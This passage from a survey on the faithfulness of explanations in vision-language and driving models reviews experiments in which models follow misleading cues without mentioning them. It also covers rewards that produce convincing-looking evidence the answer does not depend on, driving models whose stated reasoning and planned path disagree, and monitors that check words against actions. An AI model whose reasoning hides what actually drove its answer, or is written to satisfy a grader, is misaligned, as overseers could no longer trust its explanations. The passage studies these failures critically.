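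Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested a few newer models through their developers' interfaces. gpt-6-luna followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 BLINK cases and never mentioned them. gemini-3.5-flash-lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon cases and mentioned them every time. claude-haiku-5-5 followed them in only two of 49 cases with recoloured photographs. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that models from 2026 can still follow a cue without mentioning it.

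A mention of a cue in the reasoning shows that the model detected it, but not whether the model resisted it or whether it changed the answer. Establishing that the cue changed the answer requires a comparison with the uncued question. When two cues conflict, the reasoning may mention only the helpful one. If the reasoning omits a cue, the model may have failed to recognise it as an influence, as Parcalabescu and Frank objected, or the cue may have shaped the reasoning without appearing in it. In the second case, the answer could depend on the written steps, but a reader would still not learn why the model took them.

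### What the answer takes from the text

Even when an answer depends on the written reasoning, it may depend on very little of it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this on 50 of the recoloured photographs, using inputs whose misleading cues made Qwen2.5-VL-7B fail. They replaced the model's reasoning with different texts and had the model choose an option.

| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
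|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's reasoning with the cues | 3 |
| Its reasoning from the same question without cues | 30 |
| Only its answer from the question without cues | 38 |
| Its reasoning without cues, after removal of the answer | 1 |

The reasoning without cues seems to help the model, but stating the answer alone works better, and the reasoning is almost useless once the answer is removed from it. The model adopted the suggested answer in all 50 cases, including the 12 in which that answer was wrong. The last row isn't a fair test of good visual reasoning, because the text left after the removal was mostly general strategy. Still, swapping one chain of thought for another can't show that the steps matter if the chain also names the answer.

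### Reasoning with a zoom tool

Some models add pictures to their reasoning, which researchers call "thinking with images". Someone might show such a model a large photograph of a lake and ask the colour of the grebe's eye.

1. The model writes that the bird is near the left bank and that its head is too small to see clearly.
2. It calls a zoom tool, giving four numbers for the corners of a box around the head.
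3. Ordinary software cuts out this part of the photograph, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input.
4. The model continues its reasoning with the crop available. It may zoom in again, or it may write that the eye is red and answer "red".

The crop contains real pixels from the photograph, and a user can see exactly what the model received. But the crop shows only what information was available, as does the output of a visual program that another model reads before it answers.

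*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines two models of this kind, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, often after training them to imitate example responses. The model writes several responses to each question, and a method called GRPO makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.

The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and whether the response has the right format. Pixel-Reasoner's training adds a "curiosity" reward for using the visual tool. None of these rewards depends on what the crop shows. A response that answers "red" gets the same reward whether it first zooms in on the eye or on an empty patch of water. Liu and colleagues think that models learn early in training, when they are still bad at choosing crops, to ignore the crops and rely on text.

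### Altering the text and the crops

Liu and colleagues require a faithful chain to have causal consistency and information sufficiency. Causal consistency means that both the text and the crops affect the answer. Information sufficiency means that the text and the crops each contain enough information to reach the correct answer.

The second requirement goes beyond faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, because a model can base its answer on a crop that is poor evidence for it. A faithful chain could also split the evidence between text and crops, so that neither is enough alone.

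To test causal consistency, the researchers altered either the text or the image crops in a finished chain, left the other unchanged and had the model answer again. GPT-4o altered the text by inserting a mistake, such as a wrong colour, and repeating it wherever the colour appeared. The researchers replaced the crops with other parts of the photograph that barely overlapped them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two benchmarks that test small details in large photographs, one of which comes in two image sizes. The last row shows a model that Liu and colleagues trained with a new reward.

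| Model | V* Bench: text altered | V* Bench: crop altered | HR-Bench 4K: text altered | HR-Bench 4K: crop altered | HR-Bench 8K: text altered | HR-Bench 8K: crop altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 | −13.25 | −0.75 | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 | −4.51 | −0.14 | −3.16 | −0.55 |
| New reward | −17.80 | −3.66 | −17.80 | −0.63 | −16.88 | −1.66 |

Altering the text significantly lowered accuracy in every case. Altering the crops had no significant effect on DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner, and Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore the crops.

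The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the text stays fixed when the crop changes. If the model has already written "the eye is red" after looking at the right crop, that sentence remains when the researchers substitute a patch of water, so the original crop may already have influenced the answer through the text. The measured effect of the text may also be misleading, since the inserted mistake always favours one of the wrong options, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B adopted whatever answer the text supplied. A better test would change the crop as soon as the model receives it and let the model write the rest of its reasoning.

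In a second test, whose results are harder to explain away, GPT-4o tried to answer each question from the crops alone and judged whether they supported the evaluated model's answer. On V* Bench, Pixel-Reasoner's crops were sufficient for 41.0% of questions and supported its answer for 26.2%, yet it answered 87.4% correctly. For DeepEyes, the figures were 59.4%, 50.0% and 89.0%. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of GPT-4o's judgments on this benchmark and produced similar figures. Many correct answers must therefore have depended on information outside the crops, most likely from the full photograph, which these models can still use.

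### Rewarding better crops

The new reward adds a bonus for crops that contain the necessary evidence and little else:

$$r=r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{format}}+0.5\,r_s\,r_m.$$

Here $r_s$ is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_m$ is the average number of image tokens in the crops across responses to that question, divided by the number in this response, and capped at 2. Suppose responses to the grebe question use 400 image tokens on average. A 200-token crop of the head has $r_m=2$ and gets a bonus of 1. An 800-token crop of the whole bird gets 0.25, and a crop of the water gets nothing.

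Without the factor $r_m$, the model learned to submit the entire photograph, usually twice. With $r_m$, its crops were sufficient to answer 75.9% of V* Bench questions and supported its answer in 61.3%. The corresponding figures were 7.9% and 3.7% for a model trained from the same starting point with Pixel-Reasoner's curiosity reward. The model trained with $r_m$ had an accuracy of 91.1% on V* Bench, compared with 85.9% for Pixel-Reasoner on all questions, but its accuracy of 72.5% on HR-Bench 4K was below DeepEyes's 76.3%. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was not consistently related to their measures of faithfulness.

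The crops clearly became better evidence, but the model's use of them changed much less. The drop of 3.66 points on V* Bench amounts to seven questions out of 191. It was the only statistically significant average effect of altering the crops, and it was significant only when they were replaced with another part of the photograph, not with random noise. The small change in how the model uses the crops is understandable, because the bonus depends on whether a different model can answer from the crop. A response can even earn the bonus with a wrong answer. The reward therefore encourages the model to display convincing evidence, much as HINT encouraged human-like heatmaps, without requiring the answer to depend on that evidence.

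DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner both date from 2025, and larger or newer models may make more use of their crops.

### When generated images help

A crop can only show part of the original photograph. Other models draw new pictures as they reason, which could help with problems that people solve by sketching. In *ThinkMorph*, Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied when this is useful. They fine-tuned Bagel-7B, a model that can produce both text and images, on about 24,000 examples of four tasks.

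In the jigsaw task, for example, the model describes the scrambled pieces, draws them in a new order, and checks in words whether the result fits together. For mazes, it draws a route, and for charts and small objects in photographs, it highlights the relevant region.

Gu and colleagues trained one version to reason with both text and images, one with text alone and one with images alone. The table shows their accuracy. V* Bench, the second jigsaw test and MMVP (a test of visual details) differ from the training data.

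| Test | Before training | Text only | Images only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 0.8% | 49.2% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| Jigsaws | 35.0% | 63.5% | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Jigsaws, second test | 67.3% | 68.7% | 47.3% | 73.3% |
| V* Bench | 55.5% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 63.9% |
| Charts | 62.1% | 81.7% | 73.1% | 79.8% |
| MMVP | 70.3% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 82.7% |

Images help most when the problem is spatial. In a maze, adding text to the drawn route raises accuracy by only about one point. In a jigsaw, the drawing reveals mismatches that are hard to describe, but the model also needs the text. For charts, text alone is slightly better, because once the model has written down the relevant countries and their values, highlighting the bars adds nothing.

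Much of the paper's headline gain, an average of 34.7 points on the spatial and visual search tests, comes from the mazes, where the original model almost always failed. Without the mazes, the average gain is about 18 points. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning that the text-only version learned from, so some of the differences may reflect the quality of those examples.

On MMVP, versions trained only on mixed reasoning still used text alone for 5.3% of questions. They answered 81.3% of these questions correctly with text alone and 74.0% when they used images. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adapts its reasoning to the question, though the sample is small.

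These comparisons show that drawing improves accuracy on average. They don't test whether a particular answer depends on a particular drawing, which would require altering the drawing before the model continues. Unlike crops, drawings can also contain details that aren't in the photograph. When asked whether the stems of some bananas were visible, the model generated an enlarged view of the area where they would be. A model that has learned to associate bananas with stems could draw a stem that isn't in the photograph and then cite the drawing as evidence.

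### Hidden visual tokens

Words and drawings both take computation to produce, and words lose fine spatial detail. Some researchers therefore let a model reason in hidden visual tokens. Normally, a model turns its last internal state into a word and reads that word back in. In this design, it skips the word for a few steps, often 6 to 12, and uses the internal state as its next input. The researchers hope these states work like mental images. Users can't read them, however, so this design loses the main advantage of the explicit approach.

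Training usually starts from helper images, such as a crop of the relevant object. An image encoder or a teacher model turns the helper image into reference tokens $z^*_k$, and the model learns to produce tokens $\hat z_k$ that resemble them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat z_k, z^*_k),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting words, $K$ is the number of hidden tokens, $\ell$ measures the distance between two tokens, and $\gamma$ sets how much that distance counts.

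In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tokens affect the answers of four models: ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet. They replaced the tokens with uninformative ones or removed them. The table shows accuracy on questions from VisCoT, a dataset that three of the four models were trained on. The results for LanteRn and Monet are from their final versions.

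| Hidden tokens supplied | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| Reference tokens from the correct helper image | 63% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Tokens from an unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 82% | 81% |
| Random noise | 61% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| None | 60% | 78% | 82% | 83% |

The tokens made hardly any difference, and LVR did better without them. Some replacements did lower accuracy. Zeros, for instance, reduced that of an earlier version of Monet from 76% to 41%. But a strange input can disrupt a model even if the model never used the normal one. If at least one uninformative replacement preserves accuracy, the original tokens weren't necessary for it. Every model also had such a replacement on the two other main benchmarks.

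Even the reference tokens barely helped, so the models' failure to produce good tokens can't be the whole explanation. Viveiros and colleagues suspected the training data, because a crop contains nothing that isn't already in the photograph, so training does little to teach a model to use it. To test this, they covered the relevant region of each training photograph but still supplied tokens from that region. LanteRn then learned to depend on the tokens. Its accuracy was 75% with the reference tokens and 59% with noise in their place.

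They also trained it on puzzles in which one shape is a rotated copy of another and the model has to apply the same rotation to a third shape. Accuracy was 86% with reference tokens that encoded the rotation, but only 33% with the model's own tokens, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model had learned to use informative tokens but couldn't produce them. Its own tokens were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

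The argument about training data may partly explain why DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner make so little use of their crops, which also come from an image the model already has. But zooming enlarges small details, so a crop can make information easier to use.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, reached a similar conclusion about Monet, LVR and a model called Mirage. The hidden tokens hardly varied with the image or the question. Replacing all of Monet's hidden tokens with the same fixed values raised accuracy by 0.5% on V* Bench and lowered it by 1.0% on HR-Bench 4K. The researchers also wrote 30 new questions about the image regions that Monet's tokens should have encoded. Given only the tokens, the model did worse than a baseline that guessed from the question text, but given the image, it answered 76.7% correctly.

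The hidden tokens may still help in ways unrelated to visual content. In many of these models, a pair of learned markers surrounds the tokens. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tests the markers and the tokens separately and adds another model, MVH. It reports that methods that tie the tokens directly to image features make a model strongly dependent on the markers, while methods that learn from a teacher model's hidden states do not.

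These experiments cover only some of the available designs. Viveiros and colleagues used models with three or seven billion parameters, and they mention newer methods, including Laser and VaLR, that they didn't test.

Li and colleagues also trained a readable alternative called CapImagine. They took Monet's training examples and replaced each helper image with a written description of what it showed, such as the result of zooming in on an object. CapImagine beat Monet by 4.0% on HR-Bench 8K and 4.9% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, another test with detailed photographs. They also report that its written steps influence its answers more than hidden tokens do. Making the reasoning readable improved accuracy in this comparison, even though researchers had used hidden tokens partly because words lose too much of the picture.

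## Explaining driving decisions

Passengers may want to know why a self-driving car has braked, and a spoken sentence is easier for them to use than a heatmap. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* trained one network to drive from video, then compared introspective explainers, which follow the driving network's attention, with a rationalising explainer, which can use any part of the image.

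### One controller and three explainers

The driving network, or controller, receives the last four frames from a camera behind the windscreen, along with measurements such as the car's current speed. It predicts the acceleration and the change of course. A convolutional network computes features for 240 regions of the picture, an attention map $\alpha^c$ pools them, and an LSTM makes the two predictions from the result. If $a_t$ and $c_t$ are the human driver's acceleration and change of course at time $t$, and $\hat a_t$ and $\hat c_t$ are the predictions, training minimises

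$$\mathcal{L}_c=\sum_t\Big[\lambda_c H(\alpha^c_t)+(\hat c_t-c_t)^2+(\hat a_t-a_t)^2\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ is high when attention is spread evenly, so penalizing it more heavily with a larger $\lambda_c$ produces maps with fewer bright regions. These maps are easier to read, but the predictions are worse. The average error in acceleration was 2.29 m/s² without the penalty, 2.68 with $\lambda_c=100$ and 5.02 with $\lambda_c=1000$.

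The researchers then froze the controller and trained another LSTM to write what the car does and why. Every version of this explainer receives the controller's two predictions, but the versions get their visual information in different ways:

- **Strong alignment:** The explainer works directly from the features that the controller's attention map has pooled.
- **Weak alignment:** The explainer computes its own map $\alpha^j$, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's map.
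- **Rationalisation:** The explainer computes its own map without any penalty.

The penalty for weak alignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two maps, summed over time and over regions $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i\alpha^c_{t,i}\big(\log\alpha^c_{t,i}-\log\alpha^j_{t,i}\big).$$

Suppose the controller puts attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a traffic light, the car in front and the road. If the explainer's weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the divergence between the two sets is 0.63. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it falls to 0.03. Because the controller is frozen, only the explainer's attention weights can change.

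### What alignment added

The explainers learned from BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 dashcam videos with more than 77 hours of driving. Annotators imagined they were driving instructors. For each of over 26,000 actions, they described what the driver did and, separately, why. One wrote that a car was moving into the left lane because the school bus ahead was stopping.

The paper acknowledges that these sentences are themselves rationalisations, because observers wrote them without asking the drivers. The sentences also explain a human driver's behaviour, which the controller only imitates.

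The table shows how closely the generated explanations matched the human ones, measured with a variant of CIDEr, and how often people judged them correct. The sparse controller is the one trained with $\lambda_c=100$.

| Explainer | CIDEr-D, controller without entropy penalty | CIDEr-D, sparse controller | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 62.0 | – | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 62.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
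| Weak alignment | 64.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

With the same controller, weak alignment raised the score by 2.2 points and strong alignment by only 0.2. The larger gains in the third column come from a different controller, and the paper gives no rationalisation score for that controller, so the gains can't be credited to alignment alone.

Three judges rated each explanation, covering 250 video intervals per version, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of them said so. The aligned versions they rated used the sparse controller, and the rationalisations used the other one. Weak alignment beat rationalisation by five explanations, which could easily be chance. Strong alignment came last, although it ties the explainer most closely to the controller. The researchers suggest that the controller also attends to places where something important could have been, such as a stop sign,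 and that this confuses the explainer. If so, the judges may have marked explanations down for confusion that came from following the controller faithfully.

One example shows why alignment is still appealing. The controller attended to the vehicle in front, and the aligned explainers wrote that the car in front was moving slowly. The rationalising explainer didn't attend to that vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right.

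But alignment did not establish that the controller used the stated reason, and the paper's scores and ratings measure only plausibility. As the paper notes, a region with a high attention weight may have little effect on the output. Two of the same researchers had earlier developed a filter that keeps only regions that affect the controller's output. It removed about 60% of the bright pixels from such maps, but they left its use here to future work. A region can also contain several things, such as a red light and the brake lights beneath it, and matching maps can't show which of them mattered. The researchers could have tested this by editing the red light out of the video and checking whether the controller still slowed down.

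### Advice from people to the car

People can also use language to guide the controller. *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) trained controllers to take advice in words, and these predicted human driving better than controllers without advice. The controller can also internalise the advice by matching attention maps, much as weak alignment matches the explainer's map to the controller's.

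Advice is easier to test than an explanation, because an experimenter can change the words and observe what the car does. But better predictions alone don't show that the advice worked by redirecting attention, because advice such as "slow down for the pedestrian" includes the right action as well as the place to look.

### Rewarding agreement between words and actions

Many recent driving systems are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and produce both text and a planned path, or trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) presents a model that writes a short piece of reasoning before it plans. A vision-language model processes the images and the car's recent motion and writes, for example, that the car should nudge right to avoid construction barriers. A separate decoder then computes a trajectory of 64 points covering about six seconds. The decoder has access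 to the internal states for the images and motion as well as the reasoning, so the trajectory need not depend on the written reasoning, just as an answer need not in other vision-language models.

NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments labelled with structured reasoning. People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. The labellers had to choose causes from the two seconds before a decision, but they identified the decision from what the car did next. As with BDD-X, the labellers wrote the training explanations for behaviour they had already watched.

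Imitating this text doesn't force the trajectory to agree with it. The first version of the model sometimes wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but planned a path on which it stopped halfway and never moved again. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with a consistency reward:

1. Software converts the planned trajectory into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left".
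2. It extracts the intended behaviour from the written reasoning.
3. Rules compare the two. The reward is 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they disagree or the software can't identify a decision in the text.

Another reward comes from a large reasoning model that grades the text from 0 to 5 against the reference reasoning. A third depends on the trajectory, including whether it leads to a collision. The table shows the effect of each on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model. Trajectory error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

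| Training | Reasoning grade | Consistency score | Trajectory error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With all three | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows that rewarding good reasoning made the text more convincing to the grader, but the car's planned behaviour matched the text less often. The consistency reward reversed this decline, and the trajectories also became more accurate.

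The rules behind this reward check only the manoeuvre, not its cause, so they can't establish that actions faithfully follow the reasoning, although *Alpamayo-R1* describes the reward as ensuring this. "Slow down for the pedestrian" gets the full reward if the car slows down, even if the model reacted only to the vehicle ahead. The model can also get the reward by adjusting its text to match the trajectory it would have planned anyway. A high score is also weaker evidence once the model has been trained to get one, as with heatmaps after HINT training.

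Models that drive better don't always explain their decisions better. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), models rewarded for accurate trajectories made the best predictions but were among the most likely to give justifications that contradicted their actions. The paper's own method, Pinocchio, was the most consistent, as judged by Gemini, but it increased trajectory error by about 5%.

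### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether the trajectory depends on the text by changing the text and letting the model plan again. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four publicly released models, without further training: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5.

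For example, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to a sentence with left and right exchanged. They also negated decisions, inserted decisions from other scenes, deleted the reasoning, or replaced it with meaningless filler. Any change of wording might disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. If $a_T$ is the trajectory after edit $T$, $a_P$ the one after the paraphrase, $a$ the original one and $D$ the average distance between two trajectories, the effect is

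$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,a)-D(a_P,a).$$

If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the edit's effect is 0.6 metres. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average results in metres on two datasets, DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
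|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to a different decision. This is less surprising for ORION, whose planner receives an internal summary instead of the written words. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of decision, but the largest effect was only about a fifth of that of blanking the cameras.

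The released Alpamayo-R1 learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning, which may be why it depends more on the content of the text. But NVIDIA also made other changes, and its release page, *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), lists new support for navigation guidance and varying numbers of cameras.

A driving model's written reasoning may be accurate even if editing it barely changes how the model drives. If someone changes the reasoning to "the road is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, a good model should rely on the cameras. The pedestrian may have caused both the braking and the original sentence about the pedestrian, in which case the sentence was a correct report that did not influence the decision.

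Manalu and colleagues therefore also edited the images. They removed the object named in a model's reasoning, including its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasoning never treated the removed object as still present, but the new trajectory didn't always fit that reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, its reasoning was to nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path barely changed. The researchers checked these cases by eye and don't give a rate.

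### Agreement without dependence

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasoning with the trajectory that followed it. When a model wrote that it would move left or right, they checked whether its path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-R1's path matched in 59 of 121 cases and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, no better than chance.

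These results almost reverse the order from the editing test. AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but changing the decision in the text has little effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path responds more to changes in the text, but the direction it states barely predicts where the path ends. Evaluating these explanations therefore requires both checking whether the text matches the path and testing whether changing the text changes the path.

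The figures for the Alpamayo models may overstate how often their sentences contradict their paths. Some of these sentences describe a small nudge within the lane. On a road that bends left, a car can nudge right and still end up on the left, which this measure would count as a contradiction. Measuring the path relative to the centre of the lane would be fairer. NVIDIA's consistency score uses individual manoeuvres instead of the endpoint and comes from a much smaller model, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

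Other studies find a weak link between reasoning and planning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) replaced the decision in a driving model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and concluded that planning is largely independent of the reasoning. Replacing the images with contradictory ones hardly affected the model's driving scores either. An explanation like "because the light is red" from such a model would be doubtful, since its planning seems to depend on neither the sentence nor the picture. However, Manalu and colleagues found large effects from blanking the cameras, so not all driving models fail this way.

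*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) uses 7,285 questions to test whether models can identify which objects matter to a driving decision. At a junction, for example, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car may be irrelevant. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error ($r=-0.1$). Alpamayo-1.5 predicted trajectories fairly well but answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model with the same language backbone, reached 70.6%. Some of the difference may arise because Alpamayo-1.5 had become worse at answering questions in the required format, since answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

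In a single scene, they also gave Alpamayo-1.5 several rationales that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and its trajectory stayed the same. This doesn't contradict the average shifts that Manalu and colleagues measured, because those averages could combine many scenes in which the text had no effect with a few in which it had a large one. None of these experiments covers Alpamayo 2 Super, a later 32-billion-parameter model described in NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

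### Monitoring and enforcing agreement

Consistency between the text and the trajectory can still be useful for safety, even if the text doesn't control the trajectory. If the text says the car will yield but the planned trajectory has it accelerating, at least one of the two is wrong, and a monitor could intervene. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies such checks while the car is driving. The main difficulty is that the reasoning refers to things in the scene, such as a pedestrian or a lane, while a trajectory is a list of coordinates, so the monitor has to translate the words into a path.

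A stricter option is to require the car to follow its written decision, which would bring these systems closer to the explicit approach. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), most existing methods only encourage the decision and the driving to agree, through data, losses and rewards, while guaranteed constraints come mainly from rule-based software outside the model. A binding decision to brake would guarantee that the car brakes, but if the same sentence named a pedestrian as the reason, researchers would still have to test that explanation by removing the pedestrian from the images.

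## What explanations do for the people who read them

A passenger who hears why a self-driving car braked may get better at predicting when it will brake, may notice its mistakes sooner, or may just trust it more. An explanation can have any one of these effects without the others, and more trust can make mistakes harder to notice.

Suppose a bird classifier labels 100 photographs and gets 70 right. A reader who knows little about birds accepts or rejects each label, first without an explanation and then with a fluent one about beaks and eyes.

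| | Labels only | Labels with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 30 | 12 | 21 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 72 |

With explanations, the reader accepts 84 labels instead of 68 but catches only half as many errors. The number of correct decisions hardly changes, so a study that reported only that number would miss both effects.

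Let $p$ be the share of labels that are right, $h$ the rate at which the reader accepts right labels, and $f$ the rate at which the reader accepts wrong ones. The share of correct decisions is

$$p\,h+(1-p)(1-f).$$

If explanations raise $h$ and $f$ by the same amount $\delta$, this share changes by $(2p-1)\,\delta$. Explanations that only make people more trusting therefore improve their decisions whenever the classifier is right more than half the time, so better decisions alone don't show that people have become better at judging the classifier.

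### Predicting a model's answers

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) showed 280 online workers one question each, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs. Some workers predicted whether a VQA model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The first 50 photographs were for practice, and some workers learned after each one what the model had done.

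Workers who received this feedback correctly predicted the model's success or failure about 76% of the time, compared with 62.7% for workers who didn't. Accuracy in predicting the model's exact answers rose from 21.3% to 51.1%. Workers learned, for instance, that the model usually answers "no" when asked whether it is raining, whatever the picture shows.

Some workers also saw the model's confidence in its top five answers, its attention maps or a Grad-CAM heatmap. None of these made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The 280 workers were spread over many conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

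The heatmaps did contain some information about failures. A small network that predicted failures from the question and the heatmap was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 65% for one that used the question and ordinary image features. People may have been unable to extract this information. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations. The researchers didn't test written explanations. PJ-X's sentences and maps did help people guess whether the model was right, but those people had been told the correct answer.

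### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation with 950 online participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. The explanations came from Grad-CAM and from ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree, which are classifiers built to be readable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heatmap, and ProtoTree makes a series of decisions about whether a prototype is present.

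In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The table shows the results for bird photographs.

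| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species chosen when the classifier was right | Correct species chosen when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Grad-CAM helped them find the correct species when the classifier was right, but was almost useless when the classifier was wrong.

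ProtoTree scored low even though its steps are easy to describe. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood how such a tree works and could follow the order of the steps. But they could not judge the steps themselves, as their ratings of how similar a prototype was to part of the picture had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's own scores.

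The study had no comparison group without explanations, because with the species names hidden, that group would have had nothing to judge. It therefore can't show that the explanations made people believe wrong predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that *HIVE* hid the prototypes' activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which many of these models don't do. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays after pilot studies, partly because the full ProtoTree was overwhelming.

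Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

### Sentences that make a model seem more capable

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, gave VQA models a defect that explanations ought to reveal. The models received grayscale pictures, while participants saw the same pictures in colour and didn't know about the change. The researchers used only questions that a model answered correctly with the colour picture and incorrectly with the grayscale one. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. Both groups rated the models' abilities from 1 to 5.

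When NLX-GPT gave wrong answers about photographs, explanations raised people's average rating of its competence from 1.64 to 1.96. The rating of its ability to recognise colours rose from 1.73 to 2.36, although it had received no colour information. PJ-X's ratings rose similarly. The explanations made people judge the failures less harshly but did little to help them identify the cause. People still weren't convinced that the models were working well, since all these ratings are low.

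When asked what season a grayscale photograph showed, NLX-GPT answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. Sieker and colleagues suggest that such models guess colours from the question or the general context. A reader who sees green trees in the colour version has no reason to suspect that the model received only the grayscale one.

### Text and heatmaps for chest X-rays

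Accepting a wrong answer is more serious in medicine. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 clinicians, aiming for medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each clinician examined 80 X-rays. For every X-ray, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the clinician judged whether it was present. Twenty suggestions came with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a generated text explanation, and 20 with both.

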